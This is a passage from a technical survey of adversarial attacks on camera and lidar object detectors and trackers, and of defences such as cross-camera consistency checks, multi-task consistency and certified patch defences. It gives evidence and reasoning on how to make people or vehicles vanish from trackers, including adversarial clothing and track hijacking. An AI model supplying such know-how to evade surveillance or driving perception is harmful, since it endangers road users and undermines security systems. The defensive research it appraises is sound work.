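BEVCA was more successful against plain BEVDet than against the model used to compute it, which is good evidence that the attack can transfer between model designs. But changing only how BEVDet was trained reduced the attack's success by 22 percentage points. Against that version, BEVCA beat CNCA by only 7 points. With 150 independent samples, each rate would be uncertain by about 8 points in either direction, and repeated pictures of one car are unlikely to be fully independent.

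## How an attack carries over from frame to frame

The earlier tests mostly score each frame separately. But a camera records the same object many times a second, and a system that misses it in one frame can find it in the next. To do lasting harm, an attacker has to sustain the failure across frames or corrupt the information the system stores about the object.

### How a tracker bridges a missed frame

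A tracker links detections from successive frames into tracks, one per object, each with an identity number and an estimated velocity. In the most common design, tracking by detection, the tracker predicts where each object will appear next and matches new detections to these predictions, usually by overlap. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement, then corrects the position and velocity. If no detection matches, the track continues along its predicted path for a while.

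*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes two tracker settings. A track survives for up to $R$ frames without a matching detection, and a new object needs detections in $H$ frames before it gets a track. The paper uses recommended values of $R = 60$ and $H = 6$ for video at 30 frames per second. An attack that only removes detections therefore has to cause 60 misses in a row, or two seconds of them, before the tracker drops the object.

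Jia and colleagues conclude that such an attack needs a success rate of at least 98%. This is consistent with the fact that one detection in every 60 frames (1.7%) is enough to maintain a track. The timing of the attack's failures also matters. If frames were independent, an attack that succeeds in 98% of them would succeed in every frame of a given run of 60 with a probability of $0.98^{60}$, or 30%. At a success rate of 90%, the probability would be 0.2%. But real failures tend to cluster, because a pattern on a shirt may work for as long as the wearer faces the camera and then stop working. An attack that succeeds in only 80% of frames could therefore still end a track if enough of those frames were consecutive.

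### Five misses in ten frames

Suppose a tracker follows a person as number 7. It drops a track after three misses in a row and starts a new one after two detections in a row. We chose these low thresholds to keep the example short.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered misses: detected? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
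| Tracker reports | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Consecutive misses: detected? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Tracker reports | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | – | – | – | – | 8 |

Recall is 50% in both cases. With scattered misses, the tracker reports the same person throughout. With consecutive misses, it reports nobody for four frames and then reports them as a new person, number 8. At ten frames per second the gap lasts 0.4 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel 5.6 metres. For a surveillance system the new number may matter more than the gap, because it breaks the link between the person's movements before and after it.

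### Steering a track off its object

An attacker can also mislead the tracker without hiding the object for long. Tracker hijacking, a method from Jia and colleagues, removes the correct box and creates a similar one shifted slightly to one side. The shift is small enough for the tracker to match the false box to the existing track, so the Kalman filter updates its motion estimate as if the object had moved.

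Suppose a car is stationary in the image, with a box 100 pixels wide. The tracker requires an IoU of 0.3 for a match, and each update moves the predicted position by 60% of the observed error and changes the velocity by 30% of it. In the first attacked frame, the false box is 30 pixels to the right of the prediction. The track moves 18 pixels and gains a velocity of 9 pixels per frame, so its next prediction is 27 pixels off. The real box would still match this prediction, with an IoU of 0.57, so an attack that stopped here would fail.

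In the second frame, the attacker places the false box another 30 pixels beyond the predicted position. The track moves to 45 pixels from the car, and its velocity doubles to 18 pixels per frame. The tracker now predicts a position 63 pixels from the car, where the IoU with the real box is only 0.23. Even if the attack stops and the detector finds the car again, the tracker no longer matches the car to its old track. With the recommended settings, the false track can drift on for two seconds, and the real car has no track for a fifth of a second.

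In tests on 20 driving clips, hijacking needed two to three consecutive frames on average. With three attacked frames it succeeded almost every time, while attacks that targeted only detection succeeded at most 25% of the time. The experiment used a single camera and computed a new patch for each attacked frame, which a printed sticker could not reproduce. The results are good evidence that trackers can amplify a short detection error, but weak evidence about what one fixed pattern can do.

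### Training for long runs of misses

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, try to make one fixed pattern cause long gaps. They target pedestrian detectors on high-mounted cameras with a texture that covers most of a person's clothing. Part of the training uses clips of eight frames in which a three-dimensional figure moves while wearing the texture. For each frame $t$, a score $S_t$ is near 1 if the detector's confidence is below its threshold and near 0 if it is above. The loss is

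$$L_{\text{serial}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t w_t S_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \alpha^{T-t}\Big(1 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \prod_{j=i}^{t-1} S_j\Big)$$

where $T$ is the number of frames, $\alpha$ controls how the weight changes over the clip and $\lambda$ sets the importance of unbroken runs. If every $S_t$ is exactly 0 or 1, the sum of products counts the misses in the run just before frame $t$. A detection that ends a long run therefore costs the attacker more than one that follows another detection.

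With $\alpha = \lambda = 1$, the loss for the ten-frame example is 0.64 when the misses are scattered and 0.40 when they are consecutive. An ordinary average would give 0.5 for both. Training that lowers this loss should therefore favour consecutive misses.

In a simulated street junction with a camera 4.5 metres up, the longest run of consecutive misses by YOLOv2 had a median of about 11 frames and a maximum of about 29. A tracker with a memory of 60 frames would keep a track through even the longest run. Huang and colleagues also tested complete trackers and compared AdvSerial with AdvReal, an earlier attack by several of the same researchers.

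| Tracker | Longest loss in frames: normal clothing | AdvReal | AdvSerial | Track breaks: normal clothing | AdvReal | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 10 | 39 | 74 | 3.3 | 22.4 | 5.3 |
| ByteTrack | 8 | 17 | 47 | 3.7 | 13.4 | 9.7 |
| QDTrack | 13 | 12 | 13 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| SiamRPN++ | 6 | 6 | 8 | – | – | – |

The DeepSORT results resemble the ten-frame example. AdvReal breaks the track four times as often as AdvSerial, but AdvSerial's longest gap lasts nearly twice as long. QDTrack compares the appearance of objects across frames, and neither attack extends its longest gap. AdvSerial barely affects SiamRPN++, because SiamRPN++ has no person detector and instead searches each frame for a region that resembles a stored picture of its target.

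It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the serial loss. Adding it to the basic method raised the success rate against YOLOv5 from 82.8% to 85.4%, but that rate counts missed frames whether or not they are consecutive. AdvSerial also differs from AdvReal in how it joins the repeated patches on the clothing and in what it tries to suppress.

The physical tests used printed clothing, with cameras 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. The detector found a person wearing the texture in 9% of frames when they stood still, 16% when they ran and 36% when they walked, as most people under a street camera do. If detections were independent from frame to frame, the average run of misses at a 36% detection rate would be about three frames. Real runs are probably longer, but their length is unknown because the physical results include only detection rates.

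Steep camera angles also weaken the attack. In simulation, it succeeded almost every time when the camera pointed down at up to 60 degrees, but in only about 57% of frames between 80 and 90 degrees, where the head and shoulders hide the torso. In a second simulator, at 60 degrees in sunshine, textures trained on different detectors succeeded in only 29% to 46% of cases, and the detector already missed 6% of people in normal clothing. The near-perfect rate may therefore depend on the first simulator.

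Huang and colleagues then attacked Sparse4D-v3, a surround-view 3D detector that carries information from one frame to the next, on a small part of nuScenes. The detector failed in 36.0% of cases without an attack and in 65.8% with AdvSerial. They present this as evidence that temporally consistent suppression overcomes the detector's memory. But AdvTshirt, a 2020 attack without the serial loss, reached 64.6% in the same test, so training for long runs gave at most a very small advantage here.

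### One disturbance for a whole video

A fixed camera offers another way to make an attack persist, because the background stays in the same place. Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025), in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, compute a single disturbance $\delta$ and add it to every frame of a clip. With full access to the detector Mask R-CNN, they solve

$$\min_\delta\; -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} L\big(f(x_b + \delta), f(x_b)\big) + \sum_{c}\Big(\lambda_1 \lVert \delta^c \rVert_* + \frac{\lambda_2}{2} \lVert \delta^c \rVert_F^2\Big)$$

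The first term raises the detection loss averaged over all $B$ frames. The second keeps the disturbance small and simple in each colour channel $c$. The starred norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A matrix with only one non-zero singular value is the product of one vertical and one horizontal pattern, like a simple plaid. Penalising the nuclear norm therefore favours broad patterns that stay in place over speckles that trail behind moving people.

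They measure success by dividing the number of boxes in the attacked clip by the number in the clean one. The ratio was 0.06 on PETS2009, a surveillance dataset, and 0.19 on webcam footage of a road junction. The best older method they tested reached 0.63 and 0.34. The attack was much weaker when they restricted the disturbance to a single singular value, which allows only the simplest patterns, and the ratios rose to 0.45 and 0.42.

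Even a ratio of 0.06 does not guarantee that a tracker loses everyone. PETS2009 has 7 frames per second, so a tracker with a two-second memory covers 14 frames. If each person had a 6% chance of being detected in each frame, independently of the other frames, the chance of missing a given person in 14 consecutive frames would be only 42%. Jacob and colleagues leave tracking to future work.

The attacker in this test must also be able to change every pixel of the camera's output, which no object in the scene could do. PETS2009 contains overlapping cameras, but the experiment attacks each view separately and does not merge them. The experiment shows that one disturbance can last through a clip from a static camera, but not whether one could work across several cameras.

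### When the stored past is adversarial too

BEVFormer has no separate tracker, but its stored BEV features can do a similar job when the current image shows little evidence of an object. Earlier attacks by Zhu and colleagues and in SABER kept their patterns consistent as the vehicle moved. AdvMTO, by Cui and colleagues, separates the effect of the stored history from that of the current image.

The attack represents a traffic cone as thousands of small flat discs, each with a colour, a position and a direction. The cone stays in one place in the world. For each past frame, the program uses the car's recorded position to draw the cone as the front camera would have seen it, so the cone grows in the image as the car approaches. BEVFormer processes these 17 to 22 frames in order, updating its memory each time, and then processes the current frame.

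The attack changes only the cone's colours, within a limit. It computes the loss on the current detection and traces the gradient back through every memory update to the earlier images of the cone. If brightening a disc changes the memory in a way that later helps hide the cone, the optimiser can find that change even when it has little effect in the current image.

The test then switches the history while keeping the current image fixed. As in the earlier comparisons, an attack succeeds if it lowers the target score (the detector's confidence in the cone) below 0.3.

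| Current image | History | Mean target score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cone | Normal cone | 0.7933 | – |
| Adversarial cone | Normal cone | 0.2390 | 71.3% |
| Adversarial cone | Adversarial cone | 0.1029 | 85.6% |

Replacing the normal history with an adversarial one lowers the score from 0.2390 to 0.1029, even though the current image is the same. The normal history was therefore helping BEVFormer recover the cone, and the persistent pattern removed much of that benefit. But the current image accounts for about 80% of the total fall from 0.7933. Cui and colleagues did not test a normal cone with an adversarial history, which would show whether the history alone can hide an object.

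Having the pattern in the history matters more than tracing the gradient through the memory. A version that ignored the memory's gradient but trained with the same kind of history reached a score of 0.1253. Full tracing lowered this to 0.1029, a small but statistically clear difference. It hid the cone in 155 of 181 placements instead of 152, which could easily be chance. Against a normal history, full tracing did slightly worse. An attacker may therefore gain most of the benefit just because the pattern stays on a painted object from frame to frame.

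The colours matter, since random changes of similar visibility left the mean score at 0.82. But the attack works only over a narrow range of positions. For a cone given extra training at three headings, the score was 0.07 at 6.5 metres, the distance used in training, and 0.60 at 10 metres. Turning the cone 45 degrees raised the score to 0.52 in one direction and 0.54 in the other. A car at 30 kilometres an hour takes 0.42 seconds to get from 10 metres away to 6.5, so the detector would probably have reported the cone shortly before the attack took effect. AdvMTO's loss covers only the current frame, so unlike AdvSerial's, it has no term for keeping the object hidden during the approach.

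All of these tests were digital, and in the camera data they altered only the front image, leaving the other five views unchanged. The program also drew the cone without checking whether something in the scene should hide it from the camera.

### How past lidar sweeps change the baseline

For detectors that use lidar, the history consists of points instead of stored features. BEVFusion combines the current sweep with nine earlier ones, shifted to correct for the car's movement. A stationary cone should appear in the same place in every sweep that reached it. If an experimenter adds a cone only to the current sweep, the other nine show empty space there, and the detector has less evidence for the cone than it would for a real one, even before any attack.

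Copying the current points into the earlier sweeps fills the gap but repeats the same few spots on the cone, while computing each sweep separately captures its shape better. This explains why the clean score rose from one method to the next in the earlier comparison. The difference between the first and last methods' attacked scores was small enough to be due to chance, so the more realistic history mainly raises the clean score.

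Cui and colleagues also let the cone's shape change by up to 10 centimetres for BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, another camera-and-lidar detector. They then replaced the data from one sensor at a time.

| Adversarial data | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Camera only | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| Lidar only, current and past | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Both | 0.180 | 0.017 |

BEVFusion is more sensitive to the lidar data and DeepInteraction to the camera data. A test that altered only the lidar history would therefore understate DeepInteraction's vulnerability, and one that altered only the image history would understate BEVFusion's.

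### How errors become lost or switched identities

Some newer trackers combine detection and memory in one network. Each tracked object has a query, a vector that describes its appearance and movement. The network updates the query in every frame and passes it to the next, so there is no separate Kalman filter to hijack. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents FADE, a method for attacking this design.

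The first of FADE's two versions floods the tracker with false objects. The tracker keeps a limited number of queries, so false tracks can use up capacity that real ones need. The attack also makes the false queries resemble those of people the tracker already follows, so that a false track can take over a real person's identity.

The second version corrupts the memory of existing tracks. If $h_t$ is the vector for a person in frame $t$, the attack lowers its similarity to the previous one,

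$$\frac{h_t \cdot h_{t-1}}{\lVert h_t \rVert\,\lVert h_{t-1} \rVert}$$

and also shrinks its length. The detector may still find the person, but the network can no longer connect them with their own past. It then ends the track or starts a new one under another number.

The main score, HOTA, combines detection accuracy with association accuracy, which measures whether detections of one person keep the same identity. On the MOT17 dataset, the memory attack reduced the association accuracy of the tracker MOTR from 70.4% to 42.2%. Detection accuracy rose slightly, from 49.9% to 51.4%, so scoring each frame separately would have shown no damage.

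The advantage over older attacks is less consistent. The table gives HOTA in per cent on MOT20, a dataset of dense crowds. Daedalus is an older attack that creates many false detections without targeting the memory.

| Tracker | Clean | Daedalus | Stronger version of FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 55.1 | 42.1 | 40.4 |
| MOTRv2 | 59.6 | 29.3 | 29.6 |
| MeMOTR | 69.6 | 62.5 | 37.7 |
| Samba | 62.5 | 59.9 | 46.9 |
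| CO-MOT | 64.3 | 33.5 | 33.4 |

Bouzidi and colleagues argue that attacks designed for older trackers are ineffective against newer ones. Daedalus, which floods a tracker with false detections, is indeed ineffective against MeMOTR and Samba, which have the most elaborate memories. But it does as much damage as FADE to MOTRv2 and CO-MOT, so false detections alone are often enough to disrupt a tracker.

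In one selected sequence, MeMOTR lost every track after a flooding attack on a single frame. It began to recover only 15 frames later, or half a second at 30 frames per second, although all the frames in between were clean. This single example doesn't establish a typical recovery time.

These attacks change every pixel slightly and require full access to the tracker. Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated blur from sound waves and coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference. They based the limits of these simulations on earlier measurements of real cameras, but did not test the interference on a physical camera. The simulated interference lowered HOTA by 5 to 19 points on MOT20.

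### Genuine data from the wrong moment

Even unaltered images can mislead a system that combines them with data from another time. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) studies an intruder in a vehicle's internal network who disrupts the clocks or time labels used to pair camera images with lidar sweeps. Both the images and the sweeps are genuine, but the system combines an old sweep with a new image, or the reverse.

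In object detection, delaying the lidar by one frame reduced MVXNet's mAP for cars from 84.1% to 9.7% on the KITTI driving dataset, and BEVFusion's from 88.8% to 30.5% on nuScenes. Delaying the camera by one frame barely affected MVXNet and lowered BEVFusion's mAP for cars by only 7.4%. Tracking depended more on the camera than on the lidar, and one tracker's accuracy for cars fell by 73% when the camera was three frames late.

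Part of the loss in detection comes from boxes being displaced. KITTI's lidar records about ten sweeps per second, so a one-frame delay is 0.1 seconds. If a detection needs an IoU of 0.7 with the true box, as is usual for cars on KITTI, a 4.5-metre car fails once its box is 0.8 metres too far forward or back. A relative speed of 29 kilometres an hour causes that shift in one frame. Parked cars shift too, because the vehicle carrying the sensors is moving. Many of the cars counted as missing may therefore have been detected, but at an earlier position.

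Shahriar and colleagues delayed cameras relative to lidar, but the same geometry applies when one camera lags behind another and their views are merged. Wildtrack's annotated frames are half a second apart, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 70 centimetres in that time. If one camera were a frame late, its smear on the ground would point to where the person had been, 70 centimetres away, and a detection counts as correct only within 50 centimetres.

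## Defences based on agreement between views and frames

Comparing the outputs of different cameras can expose an attack that fools only some of the views, even without a description of the adversarial pattern. The same comparison can reveal a camera that lags behind the others, because it places a walking person in a slightly different spot. It cannot reveal an attack that causes the same error in every view.

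### Projecting a detection into another camera

Suppose cameras A, B and C hang 3 metres above the ground and each run their own detector. A and B both detect a woman 1.8 metres tall. The program uses each camera's homography to turn the position of her feet in the image into a position on the ground. The two positions are 20 centimetres apart, so the program treats them as one person and takes the midpoint, which is 15 metres from C. It then uses C's camera matrix to calculate where she should appear in C's image, but C's detector finds nobody there.

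C may miss her without any attack, for example because another person is in the way. Someone of the same height standing on the line between them, 12 metres from C, hides her up to a height of 1.5 metres. Only the top of her head is visible, so a miss is unsurprising. If that person stands 6 metres from C instead, they hide none of her, because the line from the lens over their head reaches the ground at her feet. A program that excused every miss behind another person would therefore excuse some that the other person did not cause. The program also needs a map of trees, pillars and other fixed obstacles, because a person detector does not report them.

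The other innocent explanation is calibration error. If a knock tilts a camera by half a degree, a person 15 metres away appears to move about 70 centimetres nearer or farther. If the knock turns the camera sideways by the same angle, the person appears to move only 13 centimetres. The program should therefore allow more error along a camera's line of sight than across it. An attacker can exploit this allowance, because a displacement within it raises no alarm.

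*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a related check for robots, which compares where the robot appears in the image with where its position sensors and the stored calibration place it. The check also reacts when a camera turns by a few degrees, which the paper presents as an additional use. In a security system, a knocked camera can therefore look like an attack. One way to tell them apart is to look at who is affected, since a calibration error shifts everyone in that camera's image, while a pattern on a shirt mainly affects the wearer.

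If neither explanation fits, the program flags the disagreement. The flag does not show whether C missed a real person or A and B both reported a false one, though a miss by C is more likely if A and B rarely make the same mistake.

Ordinary detector errors would cause many false alarms. A Wildtrack frame has about 75 chances for a disagreement, one for each person in each camera's range. If detectors independently missed 1% of people in plain view, 53% of frames would contain at least one unexplained miss without any attack, and at a miss rate of 5%, 98% would. A practical system would have to wait to see whether a disagreement persisted, which would delay the alarm.

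### When all three cameras agree on the wrong answer

The check tests whether detections from different cameras are compatible, so it can miss a coordinated attack that makes them wrong in compatible ways. If an attack hides the woman from cameras A, B and C at once, the program has no detection to project and finds no disagreement. It also finds none if the attack shifts her in all three images so that the projections meet at one false position a metre away.

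How often the cameras disagree depends on how closely their failures are correlated. If three cameras each miss a person wearing a patch 80% of the time, they disagree 48% of the time when their failures are independent and never when they always fail together. Răduţoiu and colleagues conclude that a multi-camera setup does not inherently protect against physical attacks.

A detector that merges its views produces only one set of detections, so the views cannot be checked against each other unless the system also keeps separate detections for each camera. MVDet keeps predictions for each view, but an attacker can corrupt them along with the merged map. Merging gives some protection when few views contain an adversarial pattern, but Alam and colleagues reduced MVDeTr's MODA to zero with patches in every view. On a nuScenes car, a cross-view check is impossible in most directions because only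 one camera covers them.

### Comparing one frame with the next

A single camera can still compare its detections over time. If a person's reported position jumps by 0.8 metres between frames at 20 frames per second, the implied speed is 16 metres per second, so the jump is clearly an error. At Wildtrack's two annotated frames per second, the same jump implies 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. A high frame rate therefore makes sudden displacement much easier to detect. It does not help against a slow drift. It also does not help against a pattern that hides its wearer from the moment they enter the scene, because there are no earlier detections of that person to compare.

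*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of comparison. Its detector, AD², is a separate network that monitors images from a vehicle's left, centre and right cameras, whose views overlap. A small convolutional network summarises each image, and an attention module checks the three summaries for inconsistencies without calculating projections. A second attention module compares the current time step with the previous one, 0.05 seconds earlier. The detector then classifies the images as clean or as showing one of three attacks.

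All three attacks alter the camera's output rather than an object in the scene. The first simulates blur caused by sound waves that disturb the image stabiliser. The second adds faint digital changes that make object detectors detect objects that are not there. The third simulates coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference. Sahu and colleagues ran the attacks against two driving systems in the CARLA simulator, on a 1.13-kilometre route in dense traffic. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each collision or traffic violation. The table gives the scores under the blur attack.

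| Driving system | No attack | Blur in every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | 100 | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
| Interfuser | 74.2 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |

Continuous blur clearly impairs both systems severely, but the results for the other attacks are inconsistent. Transfuser scored 23.4 with faint ghost-object changes in every frame and 1.1 with the same changes in every fourth frame. Interfuser scored 100 with medium stripes in every frame, but scored lower without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Each score comes from a single route, and one red-light violation lowers it by 30%, so small differences mean little.

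To evaluate detection, Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on one route and tested it on another, with 1,780 clean samples and 890 for each attack. They compared it with CyberDet, a larger neural detector, and with a simple measure of image sharpness.

| Method | Clean samples classified as attacks | Blur identified | Ghost objects identified | Stripes identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD² | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
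| CyberDet | 2.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| Sharpness measure | 10.2% | 100% | 0% | 12% |

AD² took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics card. It leaves the driving system unchanged, so it would affect clean performance only through false alarms. Even with no false alarms in 1,780 independent samples, the true rate could be as high as about 0.17%, or one every 30 seconds at 20 frames per second. The clean samples come from simulated traffic, which includes some natural occlusion, but a dirty lens or low sun affecting one camera would be a harder test.

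The perfect scores apply to the three attacks that AD² was trained on. They are weak evidence that detection depends on agreement between cameras, since a sharpness measure also identified every blurred sample. AD² also compares the appearance of the images, and a real poster or painted car looks consistent in every view and frame even when it fools an object detector. Nothing in the test suggests that AD² would detect a 3D-consistent attack.

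The attacker in this study did not know about AD². Sahu and colleagues argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, but that argument does not apply to the ghost-object attack, which changes pixels directly. They did not test whether the vehicle drives more safely with AD². They leave to future work how the vehicle should respond to an alarm, for example by switching to a controller that parks it.

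### Comparing two tasks on the same image

A system can also check a single image for consistency. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a network that estimates depth and segments the image, assigning each pixel to a class such as road or car. The outline of a car should produce an edge in the image, the depth estimate and the segmentation. The system extracts the edges from all three and measures the structural similarity of each pair. If at least two of the three similarities are unusually low, it reports an attack.

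Natural occlusion should cause few false alarms, because the edge where one object hides another appears in the image, the depth map and the segmentation. Shadows and painted markings are more likely to cause them, since they create edges in the image but not in depth. Klingner and colleagues set each threshold so that 5% of clean images fell below it. Their network runs at 20 frames per second, so a 5% false-alarm rate would mean one false alarm a second on average.

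The table gives the percentage of images flagged. Strength is the typical change per colour value, evidently on a scale of 0 to 255. The informed attacker knows the detection method and tries to keep the edges consistent.

| Dataset and disturbance | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, ordinary attack | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 |
| KITTI, informed attack | 8 | 28 | 77 | 96 |
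| KITTI, random noise | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, ordinary attack | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, informed attack | 38 | 83 | 99 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, random noise | 49 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The method detects strong disturbances well, but on KITTI it missed most attacks at strength 4, some of which already did considerable damage. It also flags random noise more often than attacks of the same strength. An alarm therefore indicates a degraded image, and a noisy camera at night might trigger one.

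The results show that one attack by an attacker with full knowledge of the method failed, although Klingner and colleagues conclude more broadly that such an attacker cannot fool it. The attacker had to use a smoother version of the edge comparison, because the one in the detector does not supply a usable gradient, and a better substitute might have made the attack more effective. The extra training for consistent edges did not reduce accuracy, and the segmentation score rose slightly, from 50.1% to 51.6%. But the method compares edges across the whole image, and Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that it may perform poorly on local changes such as patches.

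Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare detected objects instead of edges. One network draws boxes around objects, and another outlines each object with a mask. A pair is consistent if the two locations have an IoU of at least 0.5 and the labels match. For $M$ consistent pairs, the score for the image works out as

$$C = \frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}$$

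where $N_{\text{det}}$ and $N_{\text{seg}}$ are the numbers of objects that the two networks report. If the detector reports 10 objects, the segmentation network reports 8 and 6 of them match, $C$ is 0.67. The system flags an image if $C$ is below a threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 driving images with faint changes to every pixel. The area under the curve (AUC) exceeded 85% for all pairs and reached 99.9% for the best ones. AUC is the probability that a random attacked image scores lower than a random clean one. The paper's conclusion wrongly calls it a detection rate, which would be measured at a chosen threshold.

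Networks with similar designs worked best together. An attack on one also disrupted the other, but the two then detected different false objects. Networks with different designs agreed less even on clean images, which makes attacks harder to distinguish from ordinary errors.

An informed attacker can target both networks and also push their outputs towards agreement. For one pair, the results were as follows.

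| Attack | Detector's mAP | Segmentation network's mAP | Average $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation network | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, with agreement as an extra goal | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The last attack still ruins the output of both networks while raising $C$ to more than half its clean value. The AUC remains about 95%, so the attack weakens the defence but does not defeat it.

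These attacks damage the whole image, which makes them easy to notice. If both networks correctly report the same 20 objects and an attack then hides one from the detector alone, $C$ is 38/39, or 0.97, which is above the clean average. A score for the whole image would miss the attack, so the system would have to check each object separately. In a small physical test with a printed stop sign, the segmentation network still found the sign at 20 and 25 metres when the detector did not, and the system logged an alarm.

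The method does not alter either network, so clean accuracy stays the same, but the vehicle has to run both. Both networks process the same image, so an obstacle hides the same things from each. They may still treat a half-hidden person differently, and Chen and colleagues do not measure how often that causes a false alarm. All the tests used single cameras.

### Moving to another viewpoint

An adversarial pattern that works from one direction often fails from another, so a system that can move its camera may escape the pattern's effect. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) train two networks to do this. A perception network combines each new image with a memory of the earlier ones and updates its prediction. A policy network uses that memory to choose the next camera movement.

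The policy learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying movements and receiving rewards. The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = L_{t-1} - \gamma L_t$$

where $L_t$ is the prediction error after that step and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 1$, a movement that reduces the error from 2.0 to 1.2 earns 0.8. An earlier version of the method chose each movement for its immediate benefit and often returned to views it had already tried. The new one, REIN-EAD, learns from the whole sequence, so it can accept an unhelpful view on the way to a better one.

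In CARLA, Yang and colleagues put patches on the sides of 41 kinds of vehicle. The patches covered a quarter of the vehicle's bounding box in the first view. The table gives AP in per cent, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. PatchZero finds suspected patches and blanks them out, and this version was trained on adversarial examples.

| Defence | Clean | Patch trained over many views | Natural-looking patch |
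|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| PatchZero | 80.9 | 76.1 | 40.5 |
| REIN-EAD | 83.2 | 82.8 | 82.9 |

REIN-EAD almost eliminates the damage and slightly improves clean detection, since extra views also help with ordinary difficult cases. But as the camera moves around a car, a patch on the car's side appears narrower or goes out of view. Camouflage over the whole body would be a better test of whether the defence can restore detection while the pattern stays in view.

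Yang and colleagues examined the effect of movement more closely in face recognition, limiting the camera's range so that it could not turn until the patch was out of view. Random movement reduced the success of three attacks to between 4% and 8%, but an attack trained across viewpoints still succeeded 77% of the time. REIN-EAD reduced this to 7%. Almost any movement is enough against weaker patterns, but REIN-EAD's learned memory and choice of views matter against a pattern that works from many directions.

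In face recognition, attackers who knew about the defence succeeded at most 7% of the time when impersonating someone else and 14% when avoiding recognition. In 3D object classification, an informed attacker succeeded 29% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the other attackers. The vehicle tests did not include an informed attacker, so their results probably overstate the protection.

The policy network uses 1.6% of the computing time for each decision, and the perception network uses the rest. These figures exclude the time the camera needs to move. REIN-EAD plans up to 16 steps ahead in the face tests. If each step took a quarter of a second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover 56 metres in 16 steps. A fixed surveillance camera cannot change its position, although a network of fixed cameras could select which other view to use. Yang and colleagues used one moving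 camera and did not test a multi-view detector.

### Adversarial training and certified defences

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. At each step, the program computes an attack on the current network and then trains the network to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $S$ for the set of changes that the attacker may make. The method guarantees nothing, because the program finds only some of the possible attacks and never trains against changes outside $S$.

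Yang and colleagues tested a form of adversarial training against rectangular patches, and the results differed widely between two tasks. In face recognition, it lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 79.6% and did not reduce the success of the attack trained across viewpoints. In 3D object classification, it lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point and reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks to about 7%, but attackers who knew about the defence still succeeded 60% of the time.

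For object detection, Chen and colleagues tested RobustDet, which also changes the network's structure so that it can process clean and attacked images differently. The detector's mAP under attack rose from 0.18 to 6.2, but its clean mAP fell from 30.2 to 19.8. They note that the training could be tuned further, so a better version might lose less. None of these tests used a detector that merges several views. Adversarial training raises no alarms, so natural occlusion cannot cause a false alarm, but the detector may miss more people because its clean accuracy is lower.

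A certified defence guarantees mathematically that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer for a given image, even if the attacker knows the defence. PatchCleanser, a 2022 method for image classifiers, does this with a set of masks positioned so that, wherever a patch of the assumed size is placed, at least one mask covers it completely. If the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, the procedure returns that label wherever the patch is. With 36 mask positions, there are 630 pairs to check. The guarantee fails for images in which two masks can hide too much of the object, so natural occlusion can make an image harder to certify.

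Another approach, used in PatchCURE, limits how much of the image each feature can depend on. If each feature depends on a region $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring features are $s$ pixels apart, a patch $p$ pixels wide can change at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features along each axis. For a 32-pixel patch with $r = 17$ and $s = 8$, that is 6 of the 28 features across a 224-pixel image. If each feature depends on a region as wide as the image, the patch can change all 28. The restriction limits the damage but also removes context that helps with ordinary recognition.

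Both methods certify a single label for a single image with one patch. These guarantees do not cover attacks on multi-view detection, where copies of a pattern can appear on many people in seven images and the detector has to find an unknown number of objects and locate each one correctly.

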